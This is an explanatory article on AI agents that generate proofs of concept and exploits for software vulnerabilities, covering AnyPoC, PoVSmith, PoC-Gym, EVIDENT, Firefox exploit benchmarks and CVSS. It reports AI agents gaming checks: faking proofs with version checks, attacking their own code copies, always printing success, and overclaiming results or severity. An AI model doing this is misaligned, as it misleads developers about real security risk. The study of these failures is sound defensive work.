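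An assistant also has to recognize when to stop trying to reproduce a flaw. AnyPoC, built by Zhao and colleagues, accepts bug reports from any source and either produces a proof of concept or rejects the report. It divides the work among three agents. The first checks the report's factual claims against the code and documentation. The second tries to trigger the bug and saves the output. The third receives the files but not the second agent's reasoning, decides what sign of the bug to expect, and runs everything again in a fresh workspace. It also judges whether the scenario could occur in normal use.

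This separation is useful because an agent told to produce a proof tends to claim that it has one. Without AnyPoC, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex failed to reject 96% and 85% of false reports, respectively.

On 96 reports of real bugs, AnyPoC produced valid proofs for 62 with Claude Opus 4.5 and 61 with GPT-5.2-Codex. The same models in ordinary coding agents produced 43 and 47. Most of this gain came from the 48 reports written by the researchers' own bug finder. On the 48 reports filed by other people, Codex produced 24 valid proofs without AnyPoC and 26 with it. The researchers had used AnyPoC to help find the first group, so those bugs may have been ones it could handle well. With either model, AnyPoC left about a third of the real bugs without a valid proof.

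AnyPoC was more impressive at sorting large numbers of doubtful reports. An AI bug finder produced about 2,700 reports on 12 major projects, including Firefox, Chromium and OpenSSL, and most were worthless. Three researchers used AnyPoC to find 121 new bugs among them. When the paper appeared, developers had confirmed 108 of the bugs and fixed 92. They had also adopted 46 of the proofs as regression tests, which suggests that those proofs were good enough to maintain.

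### Time, money and setup

Running a model often costs much less than an engineer's time. PoCGen took an average of 11 minutes and cost $0.025 per attempt, and successful attempts took about seven minutes. AnyPoC, which works on much larger programs, cost $2.61 or $5.02 per report depending on the model, about twice as much as an ordinary coding agent. If its search through 2,700 reports cost the same per report, each of the 121 new bugs cost between $58 and $112, not counting the bug finder or the researchers' time. Wang and colleagues cite research from 2018 in which security experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from public reports, which would cost $400 at $80 an hour.

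These figures leave out much of the work of preparing a program to run. Zhao and colleagues gave their agents a ready-made container with the source code and a working build of each project. Old software can be particularly hard to set up. *CyberGym-E2E* notes that people found many past vulnerabilities on systems such as Ubuntu 16.04, where current agents don't run without extra work.

For the invoicing service, the time needed to write a test depends mostly on what the team already has. If its tests can create users and log them in, the assistant may need only a few minutes to write the invoice test. If the service has no test database and sends real emails whenever someone creates an account, the team might have to spend a day making it safe to test. The attachment parser is easy to build separately because it is a small library. If it depended on the rest of the service, the two-day setup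 from the earlier example would be more realistic. The team does most of this setup work only once, since the next test can use the same accounts, database and build.

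## How a test or a crash can fail to prove the flaw

A failing test or a crash supports a warning only if the suspected flaw caused it. Tests fail for many other reasons, and an agent told to produce a failing test can do so without triggering the flaw. In Kanchi and colleagues' study of library flaws, 68 of the agent's 152 tests did not demonstrate the flaw.

### PoVSmith's 152 tests

The system behind these tests, PoVSmith, worked on 33 pairs, each a Java application and a vulnerable library it uses. The libraries' flaws were already public, but it was not known whether anyone could exploit them through the application.

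PoVSmith first has OpenAI's coding agent Codex search the application for public methods (functions that outside code can call) that lead to the faulty library function. Codex reported 216 call paths, of which 207 (96%) were correct, but it missed six of 31 entry points that earlier researchers had found by hand.

Codex then wrote a test for each of 152 correctly identified methods. For each one, it received the call path, a description of the flaw and an example test that triggers the flaw in the library directly. The new test had to send the same malicious input through the application. Codex ran each test, judged the result and revised the test if needed. A script then built and ran the test independently. A second model, GPT-5.1, read the test and its log and decided whether the test demonstrated the flaw.

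One successful test involved Dom4j, a library for XML documents. XML doesn't allow the character ">" in an element's name, but the vulnerable version of Dom4j accepts "element>name", which lets an attacker tamper with the document. Codex passed this name to an application's phone book, which uses Dom4j to write its entries. The test was written to pass only if an error message refused the name, and it failed because the flaw let Dom4j accept the name without an error.

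Two of the researchers inspected every test separately, sometimes stepping through the program with a debugger. They accepted 84 of the 152 tests, or 55%. These are the reasons the other 68 failed:

| What went wrong | Tests |
|---|---|
| The program ran the test without showing the vulnerable behaviour | 37 |
| The test did not compile | 11 |
| An unrelated error stopped the test before it reached the faulty function | 11 |
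| The test did not pass the malicious input to the faulty function | 7 |
| The test did not call the application method it was meant to test | 2 |

The success rate also varied widely with the type of attack:

| Attack | Tests | Demonstrated the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Directory traversal (reaching files outside a permitted folder) | 13 | 10 (77%) |
| Denial of service (making the program unavailable) | 60 | 30 (50%) |
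| Remote code execution (running the attacker's own code) | 30 | 3 (10%) |
| Other | 49 | 41 (84%) |

Remote code execution may be harder to demonstrate because several conditions often have to hold at once, whereas a directory traversal test may only need to reach one file outside the permitted directory. Results also varied by agent. In a sample of one test per application, Codex demonstrated 23 of 33 flaws, compared with 12 for Mistral's agent and 11 for Google's.

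### A version number in place of an attack

Codex's test for a flaw in Fastjson, a library that converts Java objects to text and back, did not prove the flaw. Versions before 1.2.83 let an attacker choose which types of object the library creates, which can lead to remote code execution. Codex copied the text from the library's example test, passed it to an application function that looks up a number by name, and requested an entry called "missing". The text had no such entry, so the function correctly returned nothing.

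The test then compared the library's version number with 1.2.83. The number was lower, so the test failed with the error "Vulnerable fastjson version detected". Everyone already knew that the application used an old version of the library, which was the reason for writing the test. The failure was no evidence that an attacker could run code through the application.

PoVSmith's instructions may have encouraged this shortcut. If the library's example raised no error on the vulnerable version, Codex had to write a test that raised one there and behaved differently once the vulnerability was gone. A version check meets both requirements.

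Kanchi and colleagues plan to improve PoVSmith by running each test against both the vulnerable and the patched library. This would expose many false proofs, but not this one, because the version check raises an error with the old library and no error with the new one, as a genuine test would.

### Attacks on the wrong code

*PoC-Gym* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026) found similar shortcuts when agents tried to demonstrate 20 known vulnerabilities in Java projects. An attempt passed the automatic check if the program finished normally and printed a success marker. If the agent had received a traced data flow, the program also had to reach the sink. Of 338 runs, 116 passed. The researchers then checked which lines had run, and only 65 of the 116 had reached the known location of the flaw. Some of those 65 may also have failed to demonstrate the flaw, because a program can run faulty code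 without triggering the fault.

In one false success, the agent wrote its own copy of a project's faulty code for unpacking archives and attacked the copy. Another program printed a success message if a certain file existed, then printed a second success message whether or not the file existed. A third was supposed to create a file by injecting a command into the target program's input, but it created the file by calling an ordinary function with legitimate values.

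False successes were less common when agents had a traced data flow, at 21 of 64 apparent successes compared with 30 of 52 without one. The trace may have guided the agents to the right code, but the check was also stricter in the runs with a trace, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

Mocks can cause the same problem in ordinary tests. A mock is a simple stand-in for part of a program, and developers often use mocks so that a test doesn't send real emails or charge a real card. Suppose the assistant tested the invoice download with a mock database that returns the same invoice for every request. Customer A would receive customer B's invoice and the test would fail, even if the real query checked who owned the invoice. PoVSmith therefore forbids Codex to mock anything on the call path. *SmartPoC* (2025), which covers programs that run on blockchains, warns that a model may redefine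 a program's key functions so that its proof of concept passes.

### Crashes that come from the setup

A crash can also come from a mistake in the harness, the short program someone has to write to pass test inputs to a library's functions. For the attachment parser, the harness is `parse_file.c`. Suppose it mistakenly loaded only the first 12 bytes of every file. A valid delivery note would then make the parser read past the end of the buffer, and AddressSanitizer would report an error at line 90 of the parser, as it does for the real flaw. The developer could discover the mistake by comparing the 12-byte block in the report with the size of the file.

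False crashes can outnumber real ones. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) reports that AI-written harnesses produced 43 false crashes and 15 true positives. Many of the harnesses called a library's internal functions before the library was ready, or passed them invalid arguments, such as the wrong buffer size.

Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, contacted the maintainers of 50 projects about working together on AI-written harnesses. More than half never replied. Among those who did, the main concern was trust, because they had received many reports from earlier tools in which the runtime checker's output looked legitimate but the fault was in the harness.

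Sheng and colleagues built a system that tries to break each harness before using it to look for flaws. These checks caught 58 crashes that the harnesses had caused. Of the system's 42 bug reports, 29 were confirmed or fixed, two were rejected, and 11 had no verdict. The system also tests a library through its public functions where possible, because an internal function may rely on checks that the public ones have already made, and an attacker can't cause a crash that occurs only when those checks are skipped.

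The same problem arose in December 2025 with React2Shell, a critical vulnerability in the server-side part of React, a popular tool for building websites. Supposed proofs of concept began to circulate soon after its disclosure. Davidson, who discovered the flaw, warned in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) that many worked only if a website's developer had deliberately let visitors call dangerous functions, such as one that runs commands on the server. Such a site would be unsafe even without React2Shell. The security company VulnCheck, which reviews public exploits by hand, described the first wave as almost entirely useless and AI-generated. By 10 December it had approved 128 React2Shell exploits and blocked 127.

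Davidson also worried that people would use the fake proofs to test their own websites. A vulnerable site would pass such a test, and its owner might decide not to install the update.

### When another model judges the test

A team with hundreds of generated tests might ask a second model to pick out the false ones. In the PoVSmith study, GPT-5.1 judged 68% of the tests correctly, compared with the 55% that would have come from accepting every test. GPT-5.1 also gave a confidence level with each verdict, but it was always "high", so it couldn't help anyone decide which verdicts to check.

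GPT-5.1 accepted 103 tests, and 69 of them were real demonstrations. The value of its approval is easiest to see in odds, the number of real demonstrations for each false one. Before the verdicts, the odds were 84:68, or about 1.2. Among the accepted tests they were 69:34, or about 2.0. Approval therefore multiplied the odds by

(69 / 34) ÷ (84 / 68) ≈ 1.6

This factor is small because GPT-5.1 accepted too many false demonstrations. It accepted 82% of the real ones but also 50% of the false ones, and 82 divided by 50 gives the same 1.6.

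A team can apply the factor of 1.6 to its own tests if its judge makes mistakes at rates similar to those of the study's judge. Suppose only 20% of the team's tests are real, which is odds of 1:4. Approval raises the odds to 1.6:4, so an approved test has only a 29% chance of being real. If the team used the study's figure of 67% instead, it would greatly overestimate that chance.

A rejection was more informative. GPT-5.1 rejected 49 tests, counting 14 that it marked "unknown", and only 15 of the 49 were real, so a rejection cut the odds that a test was real by a factor of about 2.8. The 11 tests that didn't compile, which any build tool can identify, account for some of GPT-5.1's success. If it rejected all 11, its approval raised the odds for the remaining tests by a factor of only 1.4.

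Codex was even less reliable at judging its own work, assessing 62% of its tests correctly. In the sample of 33, it claimed 31 successes but had 23.

### Checks that expose a false proof

Four checks catch most of these errors: a control run, a clean environment, an assertion on the harm itself and a person who reads the setup. No single one is enough, as the control run illustrates:

| False proof | Does a control run expose it? |
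|---|---|
| The test attacks its own copy of the faulty code | Yes, because repairing the real code doesn't change the copy |
| The test always reports success | Yes |
| An unrelated error stops the test | Usually, because the error also occurs on the corrected code |
| The harness causes the crash | Usually, unless the repair happens to tolerate the harness's mistake |
| The test only reads a version number | No, if the control run uses a newer version |
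| The fault requires a state that no attacker can create | Often not, because the repair may remove the fault anyway |
| The input triggers a different flaw | Only if the corrected code still contains that flaw |

The last row matters in practice because CyberGym relies on a control run to score agents' inputs. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) examined a full run by the model GLM-5.3, which passed 1,286 of the 1,507 tasks. They judged that 89 of the passing inputs had triggered a different flaw from the intended one, and found too little evidence to judge another ten.

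In one task, the flaw was in the code that reads a font's character substitution tables. GLM-5.3's file caused a crash through an unchecked index in a different part of the font library. The file still passed the test because the newer version also fixed that mistake. The crash was real, but it would not have supported a warning about the substitution tables.

A control run can also reject good evidence. Ding and Wu found 178 tasks in which the "fixed" version seemed to retain part of the original flaw, so an input that correctly triggered the flaw might crash both versions. A language model made many of these judgements, and the counts need independent confirmation. Whatever the exact count, the two versions should differ only in the repair, and someone should investigate a crash in both before discarding the input.

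A clean environment protects against files left over from earlier attempts. Some proofs in PoC-Gym had to create a file called `/tmp/command-injected`, and the test checked whether that file existed afterwards. If an earlier attempt had left the file behind, a later attempt could pass without doing anything. Using a new random file name for each run also removes this risk.

The agent shouldn't be able to change the environment that checks its work. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that keeps its crash-checking programs outside the agent's workspace. When an agent must prove it can read protected data, the benchmark puts a new secret in a separate container each time. The researchers also read the record of the agent's actions, because an agent could get the right secret without using the flaw.

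The test's assertion should check for the harm itself. In the invoice test, it checks whether customer A received the text of customer B's invoice. Checking whether the query lacked an ownership condition would only repeat the assistant's reading of the code. For Fastjson, the test could have checked whether the application created a harmless object of a type that only an attacker would request. It would have found none, and the version number wouldn't have mattered.

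Finally, a person should read the setup, since impossible states usually originate there. If the helper `make_user` gave every new user administrator rights by default, customer A might be entitled to see B's invoice. The test would still fail on the expected line and pass once the query was repaired, so the control run would appear to confirm the flaw. The developer would find the mistake only by opening the helper.

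Reading a test carefully takes time, even for experts. Kanchi and colleagues found it very hard to recognise the false tests, because they looked relevant and often reused the malicious input in subtle ways. A developer can save some time by first checking that the test calls the real code, then finding the line that failed and asking whether an ordinary user could create everything the test sets up before that line.

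### A failed attempt does not clear the code

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a warning because nobody has triggered the flaw. One harmful execution is enough to confirm a flaw, but dismissing the warning requires showing that no execution can cause harm. Even if the attachment parser handles a thousand uploads correctly, another upload could still trigger the flaw. A line of code that rejects any file whose stated length exceeds its real length is better grounds for dismissing the warning, because it applies to every file.

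Thirty-seven of the PoVSmith tests ran without showing the vulnerable behaviour. Kanchi and colleagues infer that the applications' developers had added their own protection or used the library in a way that wasn't exploitable. That may be true of many of them, but a test could also fail this way because Codex chose the wrong input, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the failed tests alone.

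A failed attempt should reassure a developer more when the agent usually succeeds on real flaws. Suppose a suspected flaw has a 50% chance of being real, and the agent never produces a false proof. If the agent can trigger 77% of real directory traversal flaws, a failure lowers the chance to 0.23 / (0.23 + 1), or 19%. If it can trigger only 10% of real remote code execution flaws, a failure lowers the chance to 0.90 / (0.90 + 1), or 47%. The 77% and 10% rates come from PoVSmith's results and are probably too low for real flaws, since some of its 152 tests may have had no flaw to find.

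Stronger agents still miss real flaws. In CyberBinGym, agents received the old and repaired versions of compiled programs, without the source code, and failed to trigger 12% to 36% of the 100 known flaws, depending on the agent. An assistant that can read the source code has an advantage over these agents, but it lacks the repaired version as a guide.

A faulty harness can hide a real flaw as well as report a false one. Sheng and colleagues examined 586 harnesses that real projects were using and found 53 violations of their quality rules. Repairing the harnesses revealed two library bugs, including one in the encryption library OpenSSL that had existed for more than 25 years.

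### Dismissing warnings with EVIDENT

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents EVIDENT, a system that accounts for this asymmetry when filtering warnings about kernel drivers, the parts of an operating system that control hardware such as sound cards.

One of its test cases shows why dismissal is difficult. An Android audio driver has a list with room for 16 values, and it refuses any request with a count above 16. But the count is a 64-bit number that can be negative, so a negative count passes the check. The driver then copies the count into a 32-bit variable, which keeps only the lower half. For a suitable negative number, that half is 17, and the driver writes past the end of the list. A tester who tried counts of 5, 16, 17 and 1,000 would see nothing wrong, and an earlier AI filter and human reviewers had both overlooked the flaw.

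EVIDENT uses a language model to write a small harness that sets up the relevant part of the driver, but the model doesn't decide whether a warning is false. An analysis tool called Frama-C/Eva works out every value that the variables in the harness could take, and determines whether the reported error is possible.

A flawed harness can make the analysis miss a real error. In the audio example, a model might limit the count to between 0 and 16 in the harness. Frama-C/Eva would correctly find no error within that range, but an attacker could supply a count outside it. EVIDENT therefore requires numerical inputs to cover the full range of their type. It also checks that the harness doesn't narrow them later and that the analysis reaches the suspicious operation without skipping steps in the reported data flow. EVIDENT dismisses a warning only if the harness passes these checks and Frama-C/Eva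 rules out the error. Otherwise, it keeps the warning, including when the analysis runs out of time.

Li and colleagues tested EVIDENT on 200 real warnings, of which 40 were confirmed bugs and 160 were false alarms. They compared it with an earlier AI filter, BugLens, and with Codex, both of which let the model make the final decision. These are the results with GPT-5.5:

| System | False alarms removed (of 160) | Real bugs lost (of 40) |
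|---|---|---|
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 |
| Codex | 124 | 18 |
| Codex, told to avoid losing real bugs | 123 | 11 |

With three other models, EVIDENT removed 78 to 98 false alarms and again lost no confirmed bugs, while BugLens lost 4 to 17 bugs. Across all the models, EVIDENT removed 48.8% to 63.8% of the false alarms.

With GPT-5.5, BugLens was more accurate overall than EVIDENT (76.5% compared with 71.0%) because accuracy gives equal weight to a lost bug and a surviving false alarm, which are rarely equally bad. BugLens removed 25 more false alarms than EVIDENT. At half an hour each and $80 an hour, that would save $1,000 of a developer's time, or about $71 for each of the 14 bugs it lost. Few teams would overlook a memory error in a kernel driver to save $71.

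The restrictions on the model seem to be essential. When Li and colleagues let GPT-5.5 choose the input values and turned off the checks on the harness, the system lost nine real bugs. When they restored the restrictions but let GPT-5.5 make the final decision after seeing the analysis, the system lost four. In three of those four, the model made errors about how C handles integers.

The perfect record on confirmed bugs calls for some caution. Even if the 40 bugs were independent, losing none of them would be compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 7%. They probably weren't independent, because 39 came from the same detection tool and from only two driver modules. Li and colleagues also developed their checks on the same 200 warnings, though with a different model.

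EVIDENT is also limited in what it can dismiss. With GPT-5.5, it left 98 of the 200 warnings for a person to inspect. It handles only memory and number errors for which another tool has already reported a data flow, so it couldn't settle the warning about the invoice download. To dismiss that warning, the developer would have to find the ownership check and confirm that every request passes through it.

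## What an exploit adds to the proof

A failing test or reproducing input that survives these checks shows that the fault is real, and sometimes it also shows the harm. If the developer still doesn't know what an attacker could gain, an assistant can describe the attack, demonstrate it on a planted dummy record, or write a working exploit.

### From a sketch to a working exploit

On the invoice search page, a search for O'Reilly causes a database error, which proves that a customer's text becomes part of the query. An exploit sketch would explain how a logged-in customer could type text that cancels the account condition, so that the page lists other businesses' invoices. The sketch strengthens the claim of harm and helps with reachability, because it describes the access the attacker needs. It takes minutes to write and needs no test setup, but one wrong assumption can invalidate it. For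 example, if the page's database login can read only the current customer's rows, the attack won't expose any other business's invoices.

To demonstrate the flaw harmlessly, the assistant adds an invoice from a made-up business to a test copy of the service, logs in as a different customer and tries to make the search page display the invoice. If it appears, the developer knows that customers can read each other's data through that page, at least on the test copy. This supports the claim of harm much better than a sketch does, and it also supports reachability because the request goes through the ordinary page. The main requirement is a test database. The demonstration is harmless only because it runs on the test copy. The same search text might list real invoices on the live service, so the team should keep that text private until they have fixed the query.

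A working exploit would carry out the whole attack, such as copying every invoice. It strengthens the claim of harm further by showing how far the attack can go and whether other defences stop it. On the search page this may take little extra work, since a script could repeat the demonstration. For a memory error it can take a lot of work, and the result is code that an attacker could use, which is why some AI companies restrict who can ask for it.

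### When the test already shows the harm

In the failing test for the invoice download, customer A received "ONLY-FOR-B", a planted dummy record, so the test is already a harmless demonstration. An exploit that downloaded thousands of invoices from the test copy would add very little, because it still couldn't show how well the live service is protected or how sensitive the invoices are.

The consequences of the fault in the attachment parser are much less clear. AddressSanitizer showed that the parser tried to read 64 bytes when only eight remained in the file. The other 56 would come from elsewhere in memory, and the report doesn't show what the service does with them. If the service saves those bytes and lets the customer download them, the customer may receive part of someone else's document, but nothing leaks if it discards them. The bad read might also crash the process that handles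 uploads.

The assistant could test for a leak by uploading documents full of a marker phrase as customer B, then uploading `short.bin` as customer A and downloading it. This needs a build without AddressSanitizer, because AddressSanitizer would stop the program at the bad read. If A's download contains B's phrase, the leak is real. If it doesn't, something else may have been next to the buffer that time, so the developer would learn more from reading the code that handles the copy.

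Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that a proof of concept shows only that a bug is reproducible or reachable, not that an attacker could use it to cause harm. That fits the file that triggers the parser bug, but it's too strong for the invoice test, where the forbidden download is itself the harm.

Memory errors with similar symptoms can also have very different consequences. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe two flaws that let a program write outside its buffer. One, in the video library FFmpeg, affects only a few bytes, and the researchers thought it would be hard to exploit. The other, in software that isolates virtual machines on a shared computer, lets a malicious virtual machine write into the host's memory. Claude Mythos Preview couldn't turn that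 one into a functional exploit either, but the researchers thought an attacker might combine it with other flaws. By contrast, a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD let an attacker crash machines remotely, which is enough to harm a company that depends on them.

### The Firefox exploit experiment

In March 2026, Ben Asher and colleagues tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could exploit the bugs it had found in Firefox. They gave the model the vulnerabilities they had reported to Mozilla and asked it to read and write a file on the target computer, as an attacker would. They ran the test several hundred times from different starting points, at a cost of about $4,000, and the model succeeded twice.

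Both exploits worked only in a test environment where the researchers had removed some of the browser's defences, including its sandbox, which limits what code from a web page can do to the rest of the computer. In a normal copy of Firefox, an attacker would have needed at least one more flaw to escape the sandbox. Ben Asher and colleagues concluded that Claude was much better at finding bugs than at exploiting them, and that finding them cost about a tenth as much. They doubted that the gap would last very long.

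It narrowed within about a month. Anthropic turned the experiment into a benchmark with 250 attempts per model, in which the model has to read a planted secret and copy it to another directory. These are the results that Carlini and colleagues and, for the three newest models, Anthropic report:

| Model | Attempts | Working exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Several hundred | 2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 250 | 181 |
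| Claude Mythos 5 | 250 | 221 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 250 | 131 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 250 | 245 |

Each attempt starts from one of 50 categories of crash, but the model can survey the others and pick the most promising, so the last row doesn't mean that 98% of the crashes are exploitable. According to *Firefox 147*, a set of notes on the benchmark, Mythos Preview's success rate was 72.4% overall but 4.4% without the two easiest bugs. Most of its 181 exploits therefore seem to have used the same two flaws. A developer can't use this table to tell whether a particular crash is dangerous.

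The benchmark also leaves out the browser's sandbox. Other tests keep more defences in place. ExploitBench covers 41 old flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and leaves on a protection that walls off the engine's memory. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview ran its own code in the engine with 21 of the 41. In a browser, that would be like taking control of a tab, with Chrome's outer sandbox still to get past. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview also wrote one browser exploit that combined four flaws and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. Anthropic ran most of these tests on its own models, but the research institute Epoch AI also considers Mythos Preview a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws.

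So the March conclusion is out of date for the strongest models when they can choose an easy bug, though it holds up better when they can't. In another of Anthropic's tests, a model starts from one of roughly 830 entry points to open-source programs and must find a flaw without hints, then exploit it. Mythos 5.1 found at least a crash in 78.7% of trials, but it took control of the program on only 17 targets.

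A successful exploit, like some of the crashing inputs in CyberGym, can prove a flaw other than the intended one. ExploitGym gives a model a specific vulnerability and hides a secret that the model can read only by running code it shouldn't be able to run. Mythos Preview captured the secret in 226 of 898 tasks, but a model acting as judge found that it had used the intended vulnerability in only 157 of those 226.

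### Why Mozilla rates crashes without exploiting them

Mozilla rates memory errors by their symptoms and generally doesn't build exploits to see whether an attacker could use the errors. It does this mainly to leave more time for finding and fixing bugs. The approach also reduces the risk that an engineer will underrate a dangerous bug because they failed to exploit it.

The Firefox experiment shows that a model's failure to exploit a bug can lead a team to underrate it. If Mozilla had rated the crashes by whether Opus 4.6 could exploit them, almost all would have looked minor, but Mythos Preview then exploited some of the same crashes repeatedly. Its successes were concentrated in a few bugs, so the experiment gives direct evidence about only those, but they are the ones a team would least want to underrate.

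Under Mozilla's rule, some bugs that nobody could ever exploit get a high rating. This does relatively little harm because Mozilla normally fixes moderate and low-severity security bugs anyway. Similarly, the invoicing team can add a length check to its parser in a few minutes, so spending $2,000 to learn how bad the missing check was would make no sense. An exploit attempt is more worthwhile when the fix is expensive, for instance if it means taking the service offline for a day, and the result would change the decision.

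### How often models overrate severity

Projects with more reports than they can handle need accurate ratings, and models tend to rate flaws too high. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives figures from a programme that uses Claude to find flaws in important software. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 findings as high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of them:

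| Result of the assessment | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, and high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Valid, but less severe | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not valid | 165 | 9.4% |

Almost a third of the valid findings were less serious than the model had claimed. The model exaggerated severity three times as often as it reported a flaw that didn't exist. The firms reproduced each issue before rating it, so reproducing a flaw didn't confirm the severity the model had assigned.

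"Valid" findings on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard also include real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the affected code isn't normally reachable (Anthropic, 2026). A valid finding may therefore support only the first of a warning's three claims.

The dashboard's November figures look much better. Firms had confirmed 94.2% of 6,376 reviewed findings as valid. In a separate comparison of 1,868 severity ratings, the firms agreed exactly with Claude on 88%. They chose a lower rating for 169 findings and a higher one for 56. Claude was least reliable at the top of the scale, where the firms agreed with only 170 of its 302 critical ratings. Even so, of the findings Claude rated high or critical, the firms rated 96% high or critical too.

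The November comparison covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and it gives priority to those that people have confirmed as high or critical. It leaves out false alarms, and perhaps many downgraded findings, so the rise from 62% to 96% in six months probably doesn't mean that Claude's ratings improved that much. The May figures cover only one model, but they are a better guide to what a developer should expect from a rating that nobody has reviewed.

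Maintainers judge findings more harshly than the firms do. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's ratings with maintainers' wherever Anthropic had published both. Claude rated 91.5% of the findings high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, and his comparison leaves out every finding that maintainers hadn't rated. But the gap is large, and a plausible reason is that maintainers know where their code runs and, as Anthropic points out, often apply rules of their own that Claude can't see.

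Outsiders can't easily check any of this while most of the flaws remain secret. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, a post on his security blog, Bruce Schneier calls the lack of detail "a big problem". The published totals also don't separate findings that came with a working exploit from those that didn't, so readers can't tell from them how much an exploit improves a model's judgement of severity.

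### How CVSS records exploit maturity

Many organisations express severity as a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS. In version 4.0, which FIRST (2023), an association of security response teams, publishes, the score starts from the properties of the flaw itself. An organisation can then adjust it for current threats and for its own systems. The threat adjustment depends on a metric called Exploit Maturity. These are its four values, based on definitions from CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity* and VulnCheck:

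| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Not Defined | Nobody has supplied reliable information |
| Unreported | There are no known attacks, public exploit code or tools that simplify an attack |
| Proof-of-Concept | Exploit code is public, but there are no known attacks or tools that simplify them |
| Attacked | Someone has attacked the flaw or tried to, or tools that simplify an attack exist |

If an organisation leaves the metric undefined, the score reflects the worst case. Finding out that there are no attacks and no public exploit code lowers the score. Docs.rs' *cvss 2.2.0* quotes the specification's reasoning that easy-to-use public code adds unskilled people to the pool of potential attackers.

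A private exploit therefore has no effect on the metric. Suppose other companies use the invoicing team's parser, and the assistant produces a working exploit that the team keeps to itself. The right value is still Unreported, as long as nobody else has published an exploit or attacked the flaw. If the team posted the exploit online, the value would change to Proof-of-Concept and the score could rise, although the flaw would be the same. Rapid7 (2023) notes that the affected organisation is responsible for choosing the value, so each company that uses the parser should check for itself what is public.

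The older version 3 came closer to recording the strength of the evidence. Version 3's scale for exploit code ran from Unproven through Proof of Concept and Functional to High, according to the security company Cyberint. It also had a metric, Report Confidence, for how certain people were that the flaw existed. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* lists that metric as retired. A developer who sees only a version 4.0 score can't tell whether anyone has reproduced the flaw, so an assistant that has reproduced it needs to say so separately.

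## The risk in letting an assistant write working exploits

An exploit that shows the invoicing team how much a customer could steal through the search page would also let a dishonest customer steal it. People in security call such code dual use because it helps both defenders and attackers. How much it helps each side depends mainly on how many other people run the vulnerable code and how quickly they can fix it.

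### One exploit in three settings

An exploit for a service that hasn't launched can't harm users, and it stops working once the team fixes the code. The main danger is that the exploit deletes something it shouldn't on the developer's own computer.

Once the service is live, an exploit threatens a few hundred businesses until the team deploys the repair. That may take only an hour, because the team controls the only copy of the service. During that hour, the failing test for the invoice download reveals as much as an exploit, since anyone who reads it learns that changing an invoice number is enough to download someone else's invoice. But the test is no use against other companies' websites, which have different addresses, logins and access rules.

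The flaw would be much harder to fix everywhere if the attachment parser came from a public library that thousands of products use. The library's maintainers would have to publish a corrected version, the developers of each product would have to adopt it, and their customers would have to install the update. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites research on hundreds of companies, which typically fixed only 15.5% of their open vulnerabilities in a month. If the library's users were equally slow, about half of the vulnerable copies would still be in use after four months. People may patch a dangerous flaw faster, but a reliable exploit would work against every copy that remained. The 12-byte file `short.bin` would be much less useful to an attacker, who would still have to find a way to get valuable data from the bad read.

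An access rule can also affect thousands of strangers if it belongs to a web application that many organisations install. Attackers who read a public test for that rule would learn what to try on every copy.

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose rating requests partly by how much of an attack the model would carry out. On their scale, scanning a private codebase for common vulnerabilities counts as a minimal contribution, and writing exploits for the vulnerabilities it finds counts as a meaningful one. If the model also searches the internet for vulnerable targets and attacks them, that is close to full automation. They rate potential harm separately, partly by how far an attack could spread. The ratings are expert judgements, not measurements, but they explain why "write an exploit" can be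 a reasonable request for the unreleased service and a worrying one for the library.

### The case for allowing it

The owner of a program only occasionally needs an exploit to decide whether an expensive repair is worthwhile. Few of the developers who rejected Zhang and colleagues' warnings asked to see an attack, and Mozilla fixes memory errors without exploiting them. But security teams use exploits for other purposes, such as checking that a patch or a monitoring system stops a realistic attack.

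A refusal also achieves little if attackers can get the same exploit elsewhere. They could write the one for the invoice download without AI. OpenAI has predicted that many capable models will soon be widely available, including open-weight models, which people can download and run without the provider's safeguards. In *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026), Anthropic likewise expected models similar to Claude Mythos Preview to appear before long.

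The strongest models do lead on harder problems, however. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites a US government evaluation using ExploitBench, the test based on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview scored 57.2, compared with 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, the most capable models that OpenAI and Anthropic then offered to the public. Restricting the best model can therefore delay some exploits. How much that delay helps depends on whether defenders repair their software in the meantime.

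An assistant that refuses to write an exploit can still help fix the flaw by explaining the missing ownership check, writing the failing test and repairing the query. The most serious objection to refusals, that they leave flaws unfixed, applies when safeguards against exploits also block this ordinary work.

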